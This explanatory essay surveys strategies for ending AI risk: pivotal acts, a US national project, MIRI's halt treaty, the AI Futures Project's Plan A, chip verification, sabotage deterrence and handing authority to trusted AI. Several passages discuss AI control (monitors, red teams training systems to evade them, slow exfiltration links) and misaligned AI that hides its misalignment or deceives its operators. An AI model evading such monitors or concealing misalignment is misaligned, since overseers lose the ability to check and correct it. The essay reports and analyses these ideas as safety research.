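The best-known example would end the danger directly, at least for a while. In the discussion under his *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines using an AGI to build self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train most advanced AI. He says he wouldn't do this and has an easier act in mind, which he doesn't describe. He uses the example because it is about as powerful and politically unacceptable as he thinks a real pivotal act would have to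 be. He expects that, at best, only a few groups will have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, he thinks too many people will have it, and one of them will destroy the world unless somebody has already made that impossible.

Melting the world's GPUs would remove the danger only until factories made new ones. Whoever did it would have to keep melting them, or keep the factories closed, until people had learned to build AGI safely. This pivotal act would therefore require a long period of enforcement, and its success would depend on who was in charge as well as on the technology.

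### Why a limited task might be easier

Yudkowsky's rule is to choose the pivotal act that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the act that looks mildest. Persuading every government to sign a treaty sounds gentler than building microscopic machines, but to persuade them, an AI would need to be extremely good at predicting and influencing people, including its own operators. An AI that knew a lot about molecules and little about people might be easier to control.

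Even the least dangerous act would need a very capable system. As Yudkowsky points out, if ending the danger didn't require superintelligence, people could do it now. Arbital similarly notes that Google Maps is perfectly safe but can't save the world.

Bensinger thinks a pivotal act needs only something like "strawberry alignment", which means being able to trust an AGI with a job such as putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. He contrasts this with the much harder goal of being able to trust an AGI to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. If people knew how to achieve strawberry alignment, Bensinger would give humanity at least a 10% chance of surviving and flourishing.

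Even simple jobs are hard to specify. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of painting all cars pink. The AI must not paint everything pink to avoid missing a car, use cheaper white paint because it looks pink under pink light, or release machines that keep multiplying after the cars are painted.

In the same discussion, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that limited tasks are easier. She argues that what an agent wants is a natural concept that probably has a short mathematical description. A job like the strawberry one probably has no such short description, because the AI must also avoid doing harm along the way, and what counts as harm depends on most of what people care about. An AI that could work out what people want might therefore be simpler to specify than one that safely does a single job. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows how to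 extract human preferences about situations that only a superintelligence could create. Developers would have to train the system on data from when it was weak enough to be safe, and the people rating its answers could be fooled.

Bensinger concedes that limited tasks might be harder, but he has two other reasons for starting with them. He doesn't think anyone could get an AGI to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes within a few months or years of building the first AGI. An AGI that got those wishes slightly wrong might also create suffering on an enormous scale, which is much less likely if it is only trying to build a machine. These reasons are more persuasive than the claim that limited tasks are easier, because they hold even if Kosoy is right about the mathematics. Kosoy hopes researchers will work out most of the theory before anyone can build AGI, so Bensinger's case is stronger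 if they have less time to do it.

### How rivals would react

Andrew Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even if a company could do all this, planning to do it would be a mistake. Critch, an AI researcher, had heard dozens of people argue for such a plan. They reasoned that AGI could kill everyone unless its developers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

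Critch accepts that AGI is dangerous and that other projects can't be left to continue indefinitely, but denies that the first group has to stop them by itself. Long before it has AGI, a leading company will probably have systems that can do things outsiders thought impossible. It can show these systems to influential people with no stake in the race, who can help bring in regulation.

He also thinks the plan would do harm even if nobody carried it out. Employees move between companies, so rivals would learn that the company was prepared to invade their property. They would fear for their safety, race harder and take more risks. Inside the company, people hired for their willingness to act against the rest of the world would begin to distrust each other. If they got a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them, perhaps without checking whether it was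 deceiving them.

This objection is strong against a company that openly plans a pivotal act, and secrecy would help only until someone left and revealed the plan. It is weaker against a group that already has a safe AGI and is deciding what to do next, since most of the racing has happened by then. But few groups would be ready to carry out a pivotal act they hadn't planned.

Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers building and controlling the means to do it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposes that many companies and governments share the work. His example is an "immune system" for AI, in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue system. One country might design the devices while others install them, and people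 could correct mistakes along the way because the whole world wouldn't change at once.

A commenter quoted in *pivotal acts means something specific* similarly says that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Arbital's card game supports this more than its strict definition of "pivotal" suggests. A card that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% isn't pivotal, but forty cards that each add one percentage point would raise it to 90%.

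### Would a shared process be too late?

Critics of the shared approach doubt that institutions will act. One person who replied to Critch agreed that unilateral force was a bad idea but wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". Saying that the United Nations should stop AI doesn't help someone who can't persuade it to care about AI. An international programme that begins when the first AGI appears will also probably finish too late if AGI spreads beyond a few groups within two years.

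The timing problem is less serious if the process starts early, as Critch intends. Governments could inspect data centres and prepare emergency shutdowns before anyone has AGI. They would need to take the danger seriously on the evidence of weaker systems, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether they would.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's immune system sounds less frightening only because Critch left out the details. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to let them. Any process that reliably stopped everyone would have to settle both questions, probably by force. Critch's proposal would still involve coercion, but by governments acting under an agreement instead of a company acting alone. That would frighten other countries less, and no single leader's mistake would decide the outcome.

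### One country takes the lead

A government could also try to take the decisive step alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which MIRI's governance researchers published in May 2025, examines a "US National Project" based on scenarios from Amodei and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth model discussed earlier. In this scenario, the US government takes control of American AI development and races to build superintelligence. It uses the superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough military superiority to effectively take over the world), then prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI.

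Compared with leaving AI to private companies, this has some attractions. A single project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. But the plan works only if seven conditions all hold:

| What has to hold | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The United States stays ahead | China overtakes it |
| Dangerous capabilities don't spread | Terrorists get AI that helps them make biological weapons |
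| There is no war | Russia threatens a nuclear attack if the project tries to automate AI research |
| AI keeps improving | Further progress needs more computing power than the country owns |
| The systems are aligned | Alignment is possible, but the project is in too much of a hurry |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage | Rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons |
| The government uses its power well | Leaders seize permanent power, or fear of abuse stops anyone from using the system |

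Some of these conditions conflict. Staying ahead requires speed, while aligning the systems may require years of careful work. The closer the project comes to making nuclear retaliation impossible, the more reason its rivals have to attack before it succeeds. Critch's worry about frightened competitors is much more serious when those competitors have nuclear weapons.

Winning would not be enough either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines success as a stable world in which people can reflect carefully on their future, with no significant risk of extinction from year to year and no permanent authoritarian rule. The victor would have to interfere in other countries only as much as stability required. Winning does not make this restraint likely, because nobody could resist the victorious government or force it to stop.

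If a government pursued the plan anyway, MIRI's researchers think it might be much safer to aim for one specific strategic capability than to build superintelligence and then look for a use. This applies the idea of minimal aligned AGI to a state. The project might not need to attack anyone if it could demonstrate what its systems could do, credibly promise to share the benefits, or build strong enough defences. But other countries would find it hard to believe promises from a country that is about to become too powerful to resist.

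MIRI's researchers judge the strategy unacceptably dangerous, with a high risk of losing control of AI, of war and of lasting tyranny. They would rather such a project switched to stopping AI development. Centralisation might make this easier, since there would be fewer developers to stop, but the people in a project created to win a race would be unusually reluctant to conclude that they should not be racing.

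### How MIRI changed its mind

MIRI began to lose confidence in its own part of the plan within three years. From 2017 it had tried to find new foundations for AI that developers could understand and align, without relying on the usual training method, which gradually adjusts a system to make fewer errors. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly, but progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. A MIRI employee quoted in *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025) still thinks the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing.

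The failure affected more than one research programme, because MIRI's chain needed developers to choose kinds of AI that they could understand in detail, and the failed work was meant to help them do so. In 2025 MIRI's governance researchers wrote that the field was on course to build superintelligence with "little to no understanding of how these systems function".

By January 2024, MIRI (2024) had made policy and public communication its main priorities. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. It had previously put more hope in a technical solution because such an agreement was so obviously difficult. It changed its mind because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than it expected. Even so, it thought policy was "very unlikely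 to save us" and chose it because every other plan looked worse.

That history gives Critch some support, because outsiders proved easier to persuade than MIRI had assumed and began to listen before anyone had built AGI. It doesn't show that they will act in time, and someone more optimistic about alignment than MIRI could still see a pivotal act as an option.

MIRI doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Arbital lists powerful enhancement of human intelligence as a possible pivotal act, so Soares and Yudkowsky still hope for a decisive technical step, but they no longer expect the first AGI to provide it.

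## Could an agreement to hold AI back end the danger, or only postpone it?

Two groups have worked out in detail how an agreement to hold AI back could operate. Researchers at MIRI, which now wants governments to agree to a halt, would stop progress for as long as it takes to solve alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would let progress continue slowly under rules that the United States and China enforce together.

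### MIRI's draft: a halt with no end date

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, to enforce a global halt. The halt has to be global because other developers are close behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

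The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The agreement would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither below that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models that need no more operations than companies have already used. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as those in self-driving cars.

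Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep together more computing power than sixteen H100s provide. The H100, an Nvidia chip, is the usual unit of AI computing power, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them into the data centres.

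The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so interviews and whistleblower programmes could cover most of them. If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would first impose sanctions, then try to disrupt the country's project by whatever other means it chose.

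The coalition might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed on which methods would work for superintelligence. It would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build it. MIRI's researchers want development to stop well before anyone has AI that can automate much of AI research, because once such AI exists, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so an agreement signed now might need some of those more intrusive controls.

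### Plan A: raising the ceiling together

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario that its authors offer as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped with the writing, sets out the agreement, called Plan A, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so auditors can follow each chip to a licensed customer.
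2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to many of the others.
3. They move nearly all of these chips into data centres that both sides audit, with monitoring equipment that engineers would need one or two years to get ready.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time and rate in both countries.

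Companies keep training and selling AI under this ceiling. The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, and the two countries put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, people trust AI enough to give it some authority over preventing catastrophe.

Some readers doubt that anyone could hold AI at that level for years. One of them, replying to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argued that superintelligence would arrive long before 2040. One of the plan's authors asked who would build it, since inspectors would be watching both the legal research and how people use the expert-level systems. The reader replied that people would lose control of those systems, however strict the rules, and called a million digital von Neumanns "an apocalyptic event". The author's point is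 a good one about human cheats, but it is weaker against the worry about losing control, because it depends on the monitoring working on AI as clever as the people who designed the monitoring.

### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the worst case, where China has hidden the other 1.5% and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can, the group calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

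A commenter on *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes a passage from the scenario's supplement that gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert. This assumes that China starts a year before the deal, and that the United States enforces the deal competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of the cheating. The 1.5% figure is therefore slightly pessimistic by the group's own standards.

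The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 1.5% is still three million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the computing power China had at that time, so three million would be more than its whole stock. Scher and colleagues warn that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

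One reader couldn't see why a hidden project would need over ten years to do what open projects were about to do in one. In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project replied that computing power drives progress. In the version where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, 1/200 of the roughly 100 million that the world's open AI research had before the deal.

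This reply holds only if the hidden project can't make up the difference with better algorithms. That condition is hard for Plan A to meet because it requires companies to publish their research, which a hidden project could use. The plan therefore restricts work on new algorithms and lets legal AI improve mainly through more computing power, which a hidden project can't copy. Plan A estimates about a 10% chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself dissolves or seriously degrades by then.

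Someone also has to interpret what inspections find. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* (2026) observes that a person under great pressure must decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project. New algorithms are even harder to judge. A commenter on the scenario imagines an Indian company that publishes a way to make its AI more pleasant to use, which turns out to make it smarter too. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and rivals copy the technique before it acts. The commenter doubts that rules on algorithms could slow progress by more than half, and would rather control chips and factories, which inspectors can see.

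### What wears an agreement down

As algorithms improve, any fixed limit on computation allows more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and so fit under MIRI's limit. After ten years, it would take about 59,000 times less computation than today. Training that now takes sixteen H100s four years would take the same chips 35 minutes, and governments would have to inspect home computers. If the research ban slowed the yearly reduction to a factor of 1.2, the computation needed would fall only sixfold in ten years, which is why MIRI's researchers consider the ban necessary.

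Chips also get cheaper and faster. Alexander expects that a dangerous AI will eventually need no more hardware than a university department can afford. Once that happens, no government can be sure that a rival isn't hiding enough hardware to build one. Stopping this trend completely might require slowing the whole computer industry.

Political breakdown could come sooner than either. Alexander cites START and New START as precedents, along with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. He leaves out the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it and built a bomb. The authors give an agreement a 50% chance of failing within about ten years. If the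 yearly risk is constant, it has an 18% chance of lasting 25 years and a 3% chance of lasting 50.

A failed agreement could leave the world worse off than before. Researchers call one version of this problem "dry tinder". Plan A adds a great deal of computing power but bars developers from using it for a rapid intelligence explosion. If the rules collapsed, developers could switch all of it to that purpose. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a renewed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the original. Plan A's solution, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), is to destroy the computing power added since the deal, for example with kill switches that the rival country controls. Each side would have to trust its rival not to use the switches for any other reason.

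So an agreement mostly delays the transition to superintelligence, and delay alone doesn't make the transition less risky. Suppose the transition carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year. Going ahead now gives a 70% chance of survival. Waiting ten years and then going ahead in the same way gives 69%. If people use the ten years to halve the risk from AI, the chance rises to 84%.

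### What should people do with the time?

Both groups want to use the time gained for alignment research, but they disagree about who should do it. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. He says it might be enough if they first built trustworthy AI researchers of about human ability, because a billion of them working at a hundred times human speed could plausibly finish in a few years. He expects alignment to take years rather than months, partly because an AI that knows it is misaligned may hide this until it no longer has to, so developers can't simply wait for problems to appear and then fix them. Even if governments adopted Plan A, he would put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

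MIRI's researchers call relying on AI for this work an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones are more dangerous to use. Early systems may also be misaligned, in which case people would be relying on the systems they are trying to make safe.

Another proposal, which Soares and Yudkowsky also favour, is to make people cleverer first. Supporters say that a world whose average intelligence was three standard deviations higher would see options nobody can see today. One of the scenario's writers replied that this is very unlikely to happen within even sixty years, and that a small group of enhanced people might simply build superintelligence faster. Many of the people racing to build it now are already very intelligent. The wait is also a serious problem. A child born in 2032 with edited genes would be 25 in 2057, so the halt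 would have to last about as long as START and New START combined before the first of these people could contribute much.

A third hope is that politics and public reasoning will improve. One commenter notes that Europe has become much more peaceful and democratic since 1926, and would feel better about restarting AI in 2126 if the great powers were then as friendly as France and Germany are now. This comparison skips the years between 1926 and now, which include the Second World War. The improvements hoped for in the scenario are more specific, such as reliable lie detectors and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe.

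People who think the work will take several decades tend to prefer a full shutdown of AI development, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A but rejects it because it expects any shutdown agreement to break down eventually. Some of the project's readers would make a breakdown less dangerous by destroying the factories that make advanced chips, the machines that equip those factories and many of the existing chips. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI might take ten to twenty years, giving governments time to negotiate again.

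The main argument for Plan A over a shutdown is that hidden projects would be more dangerous in a shutdown. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips are of little use, because the legal AI systems are far ahead. If everyone else has stopped, the same chips could give their owner the most powerful AI in the world. At half their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than six hours. Supporters of the shutdown answer that spies would probably find the project, that chips wear out in about five years, and that a country without robot factories would take a long time to turn clever software into military power. On these arguments, dismantling the industry looks better than a shutdown that leaves it standing, though it also requires the most from governments at the start.

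### Should research itself be secret?

Some critics think Plan A controls the wrong thing, because it will no longer matter who controls the large data centres if researchers publish an algorithm that can reach superintelligence on modest hardware. By one commonly used estimate, the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms may exist. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven when Google researchers published it in 2017, a gain that would have taken nearly two years at the usual rate.

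One critic would therefore restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and punish anyone who spread it. The AI Futures Project prefers openness because outsiders can then check what companies are doing, and because companies have less reason to look for better algorithms if they must give them away. One of its authors has since conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing, since researchers also like to publish.

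Keeping a discovery from the public would reduce the number of people who could misuse it, but wouldn't stop the two states with the most hardware. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as this critic proposes, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm discovered there, and each could run it in secret. Not doing the research at all, which is MIRI's approach, would avoid this problem but require policing what scientists work on.

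### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to race ahead. The three think this already roughly describes relations between the great powers. To make the arrangement more stable, they want states to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

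The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Sabotage, however, has to come before the rival succeeds, on the basis of uncertain evidence about its progress. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of making a real attempt in any given year, and that spies would detect 90% of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About five alarms in six would then be false. A government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking ordinary research, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late.

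The threat of sabotage is probably more stable as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one, because inspections would make false alarms rarer. But the threat weakens for the same reasons that an agreement does. Physical attacks can't destroy an algorithm, and a project that needs only a few hundred chips is hard to find.

### What delay costs

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence is the main attempt to work out when waiting is no longer worthwhile. It counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that average to 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

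When waiting is possible, the answer depends on how fast safety improves. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if people launched today and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. In the simplest version of his model, the best time to wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

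and if this is negative, people should launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress on safety often favours launching at once, because people die while they wait and gain little safety in return. When the risk shrinks by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only until the risk falls to about 19%, however high it started. Few people would accept a 19% chance of human extinction. The model's threshold is that high because it counts extinction as the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, most of whom would die within decades anyway. A similar formula discussed earlier, which counted only threats to humanity as a whole, gave a threshold of about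 1%.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. In his more detailed models, the best strategy is therefore often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under Plan A, most of the waiting also comes after very capable systems exist, though it lasts longer. MIRI would stop earlier because it doubts that people could control such systems during the pause.

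The case for a long delay is stronger if fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom notes that if medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, people could wait fifty years for AGI with a lower risk of dying than they now face in ten. Under Plan A, expert-level AI might bring such treatments long before superintelligence.

He also warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. A global ban could also become permanent by default, since each generation of leaders might prefer to leave the risk to the next.

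He thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he also thinks the leaders are only a few months apart. A few months is too short for most of the waits in the table, so anyone who thinks the risk is high and falls slowly needs governments to be involved, which brings its own dangers.

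### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

No binding international limit on AI capabilities exists. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. As Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control.

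American companies face few new limits at home. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord covers how companies manage their work but doesn't limit how capable their systems can become. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

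The two governments could still build on the dialogue. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use it to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Preparing now could help even if neither side wants a deal yet, because the monitoring equipment takes a year or two to develop and Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

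Agreeing on terms may be harder than verifying them. Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Critics whom Mowshowitz quotes reply that China won't sign anything that keeps it behind, and the United States will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz adds that governments have often made concessions that looked impossible until shortly before they signed. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because much of China's progress depends on American progress and would slow too. He and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

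## Could trusted AI systems be given the job of keeping the world safe?

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to hold AI back forever. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's reasoning that treaties don't last, so the race to superintelligence will restart one day and had better restart "under good conditions". In the scenario, those conditions arrive around 2040, when people trust AI systems enough to hand them final authority over the functions that prevent catastrophe.

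The argument for giving AI systems this job is that, once alignment is solved, many of the remaining dangers come from people. Leaders start wars, officers misread warnings, and governments cheat on agreements. The usual safeguard is another person, who may be absent or wrong. It was largely luck that Arkhipov was aboard the submarine B-59 to refuse to launch its nuclear torpedo. A reliable AI system with a veto over nuclear weapons would provide the same kind of check on every submarine and at every missile base. It would also reduce the risk for as long as it worked, whereas a treaty does so only until a country withdraws.

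### Two layers of government

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander divides government into a "sovereignty layer", which passes to the AI, and a "policy layer", which people keep. The AI Futures Project hasn't officially endorsed his account of the plan. The first three rows below follow his division, and the last two are harder cases it leaves open.

| Decision | Who has the final say |
|---|---|
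| Someone attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch for no reason | The AI, which controls the missiles and refuses |
| A government tries to break the agreement on AI | The AI |
| A president changes taxes, schools or health care | People |
| A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack orders retaliation | Unclear |
| Two people each claim to be the lawful president and give opposite orders | Unclear |

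Alexander thinks there is no need to hurry after the handover. Until then, delay is dangerous because the agreement may collapse, a hidden project may succeed, or countries may go to war. If aligned AI has the final say over all of these, waiting is much less dangerous. The scenario has an intelligence explosion soon after 2040, but he says this is only for the sake of the story. If the AI systems reported that they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time. The handover would then end the acute risk period, and something like MIRI's stable period could begin.

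The word "aligned" has to cover a lot, including whether an AI system would retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the system would veto an American launch even then, America is safe only if every rival's missiles would also stay in their silos, because a veto on one side alone is a form of disarmament. The United States and China would therefore have to hand over control together, with each able to check the other's system, and include Russia, which has more warheads than either.

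### What has to be true first

At least four conditions have to hold before a handover is safe:

- The systems are aligned, and their judgment is good enough that they won't block the wrong order in a crisis.
- People can verify this, and don't have to take the systems' word for it.
- The systems stay aligned as they learn and as they build their successors.
- The people who set the systems' goals have a legitimate claim to do so.

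Giving AI systems good judgment may be as hard as giving them good intentions. A reader of the scenario pointed out that it leaves some philosophical questions to AI, such as what counts as torture. The AI Futures Project conceded in reply that making AI philosophically competent enough "may be very difficult and not happen by default".

For verification, the scenario relies heavily on lie detectors that work on both people and AI. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, gives about a 70% chance that they will be reliable in time. It also points out that no lie detector would catch an AI that sincerely but wrongly believes it is aligned. The reviewer notes that the scenario's mood suggests the handover will go well, though the text seems to avoid calling the decision wise.

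The legitimacy condition would matter even if the technical ones were met. Daniel Kokotajlo told the legal site Lawfare in August 2026 that racing to superintelligence would be "a power grab" even if the resulting systems were perfectly obedient, because whoever they obeyed might be able to control the government. Plan A tries to prevent this by spreading similar AI across many companies and countries and publishing how developers train it. Alexander expects that each country will either give its systems its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The systems would then settle conflicts by bargaining in ways people couldn't follow, which makes it unclear how the public could meaningfully consent to the results.

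The public would also have little time to agree to the handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and the handover comes two years later. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before its release, wanted a slower handover. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that he and the plan's authors would also prefer a slower one.

### From guarded AI to trusted AI

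Nobody can begin with a trusted system, so every proposal starts with trying to get useful work out of AI that people don't trust. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes how this might go during the 2030s.

Developers first focus on control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. Several AI systems from other companies monitor everything it does, while testing teams train other systems to evade the monitors and then fix the weaknesses they find. Alexander adds that connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades.

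The developers probably discover that their guarded systems are misaligned, with vices such as occasional dishonesty. They then do ordinary science, changing the training, observing the results, and looking inside the systems to learn what they are thinking. After a few years they have AI at the level of top experts that is honest as far as anyone can tell, and textbooks explaining how it became so. Kokotajlo calls this alignment "non-robust" because nobody can prove that the AI will stay honest in untested situations, or that anything it builds will be honest.

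The plan is to employ AI systems that are good enough to do useful work but can't yet be trusted with authority. Huge numbers of them would work on the harder problem of building systems that can be, perhaps by replacing today's neural networks with designs whose behaviour people can prove things about. People would hand over authority only after that problem was solved. If it turns out to have no solution, they can keep postponing the handover.

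The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a similar sequence in two 2025 essays. In *AI for AI Safety* he describes a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI can contribute a great deal to safety but could not yet overpower humanity, given reasonable precautions. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* he asks how people could tell whether the AI's research was good. He separates empirical research, where people can rerun an experiment, from conceptual research, where even human experts disagree about which arguments are sound. He suggests automating the empirical part first and using the results, such as better ways of seeing what a model is thinking, to decide whether to trust AI with the conceptual part. He thinks this has a real chance of working but could easily fail, partly because developers may not allow enough time.

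According to Kokotajlo, MIRI's researchers expect the process to go wrong near the start. They think the people in charge would approve AI systems that only seemed aligned, so the honest AI workforce that the later stages depend on would never exist. He also thinks doubts about the later stages are reasonable. He thinks people would probably succeed if they carried out Plan A really well, but he doesn't expect them to solve these problems in time in the real world.

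### Can each generation vouch for the next?

AI will keep changing, so the systems that people check will not be the ones that eventually guard the world. The alignment researcher Josh Clymer addresses this problem in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). He aims to make human safety researchers like himself obsolete. Under his plan, they don't need to align a superintelligence, only to build AI that does the rest of the work at least as carefully as they would. They would start with agents about as capable as themselves, which would build and check slightly more capable ones, and so on.

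Yudkowsky, commenting on the proposal, compared it to putting people with an IQ of 60 in control of people with an IQ of 80, and continuing upwards until somebody is running a government. Clymer answered that each generation of AI would create the next one rather than control it. The people at the start couldn't restrain the systems at the end, but he hopes they could still trust them. If people have good reason to trust the first generation, and it has good reason to trust the second, then people have some reason to trust the second.

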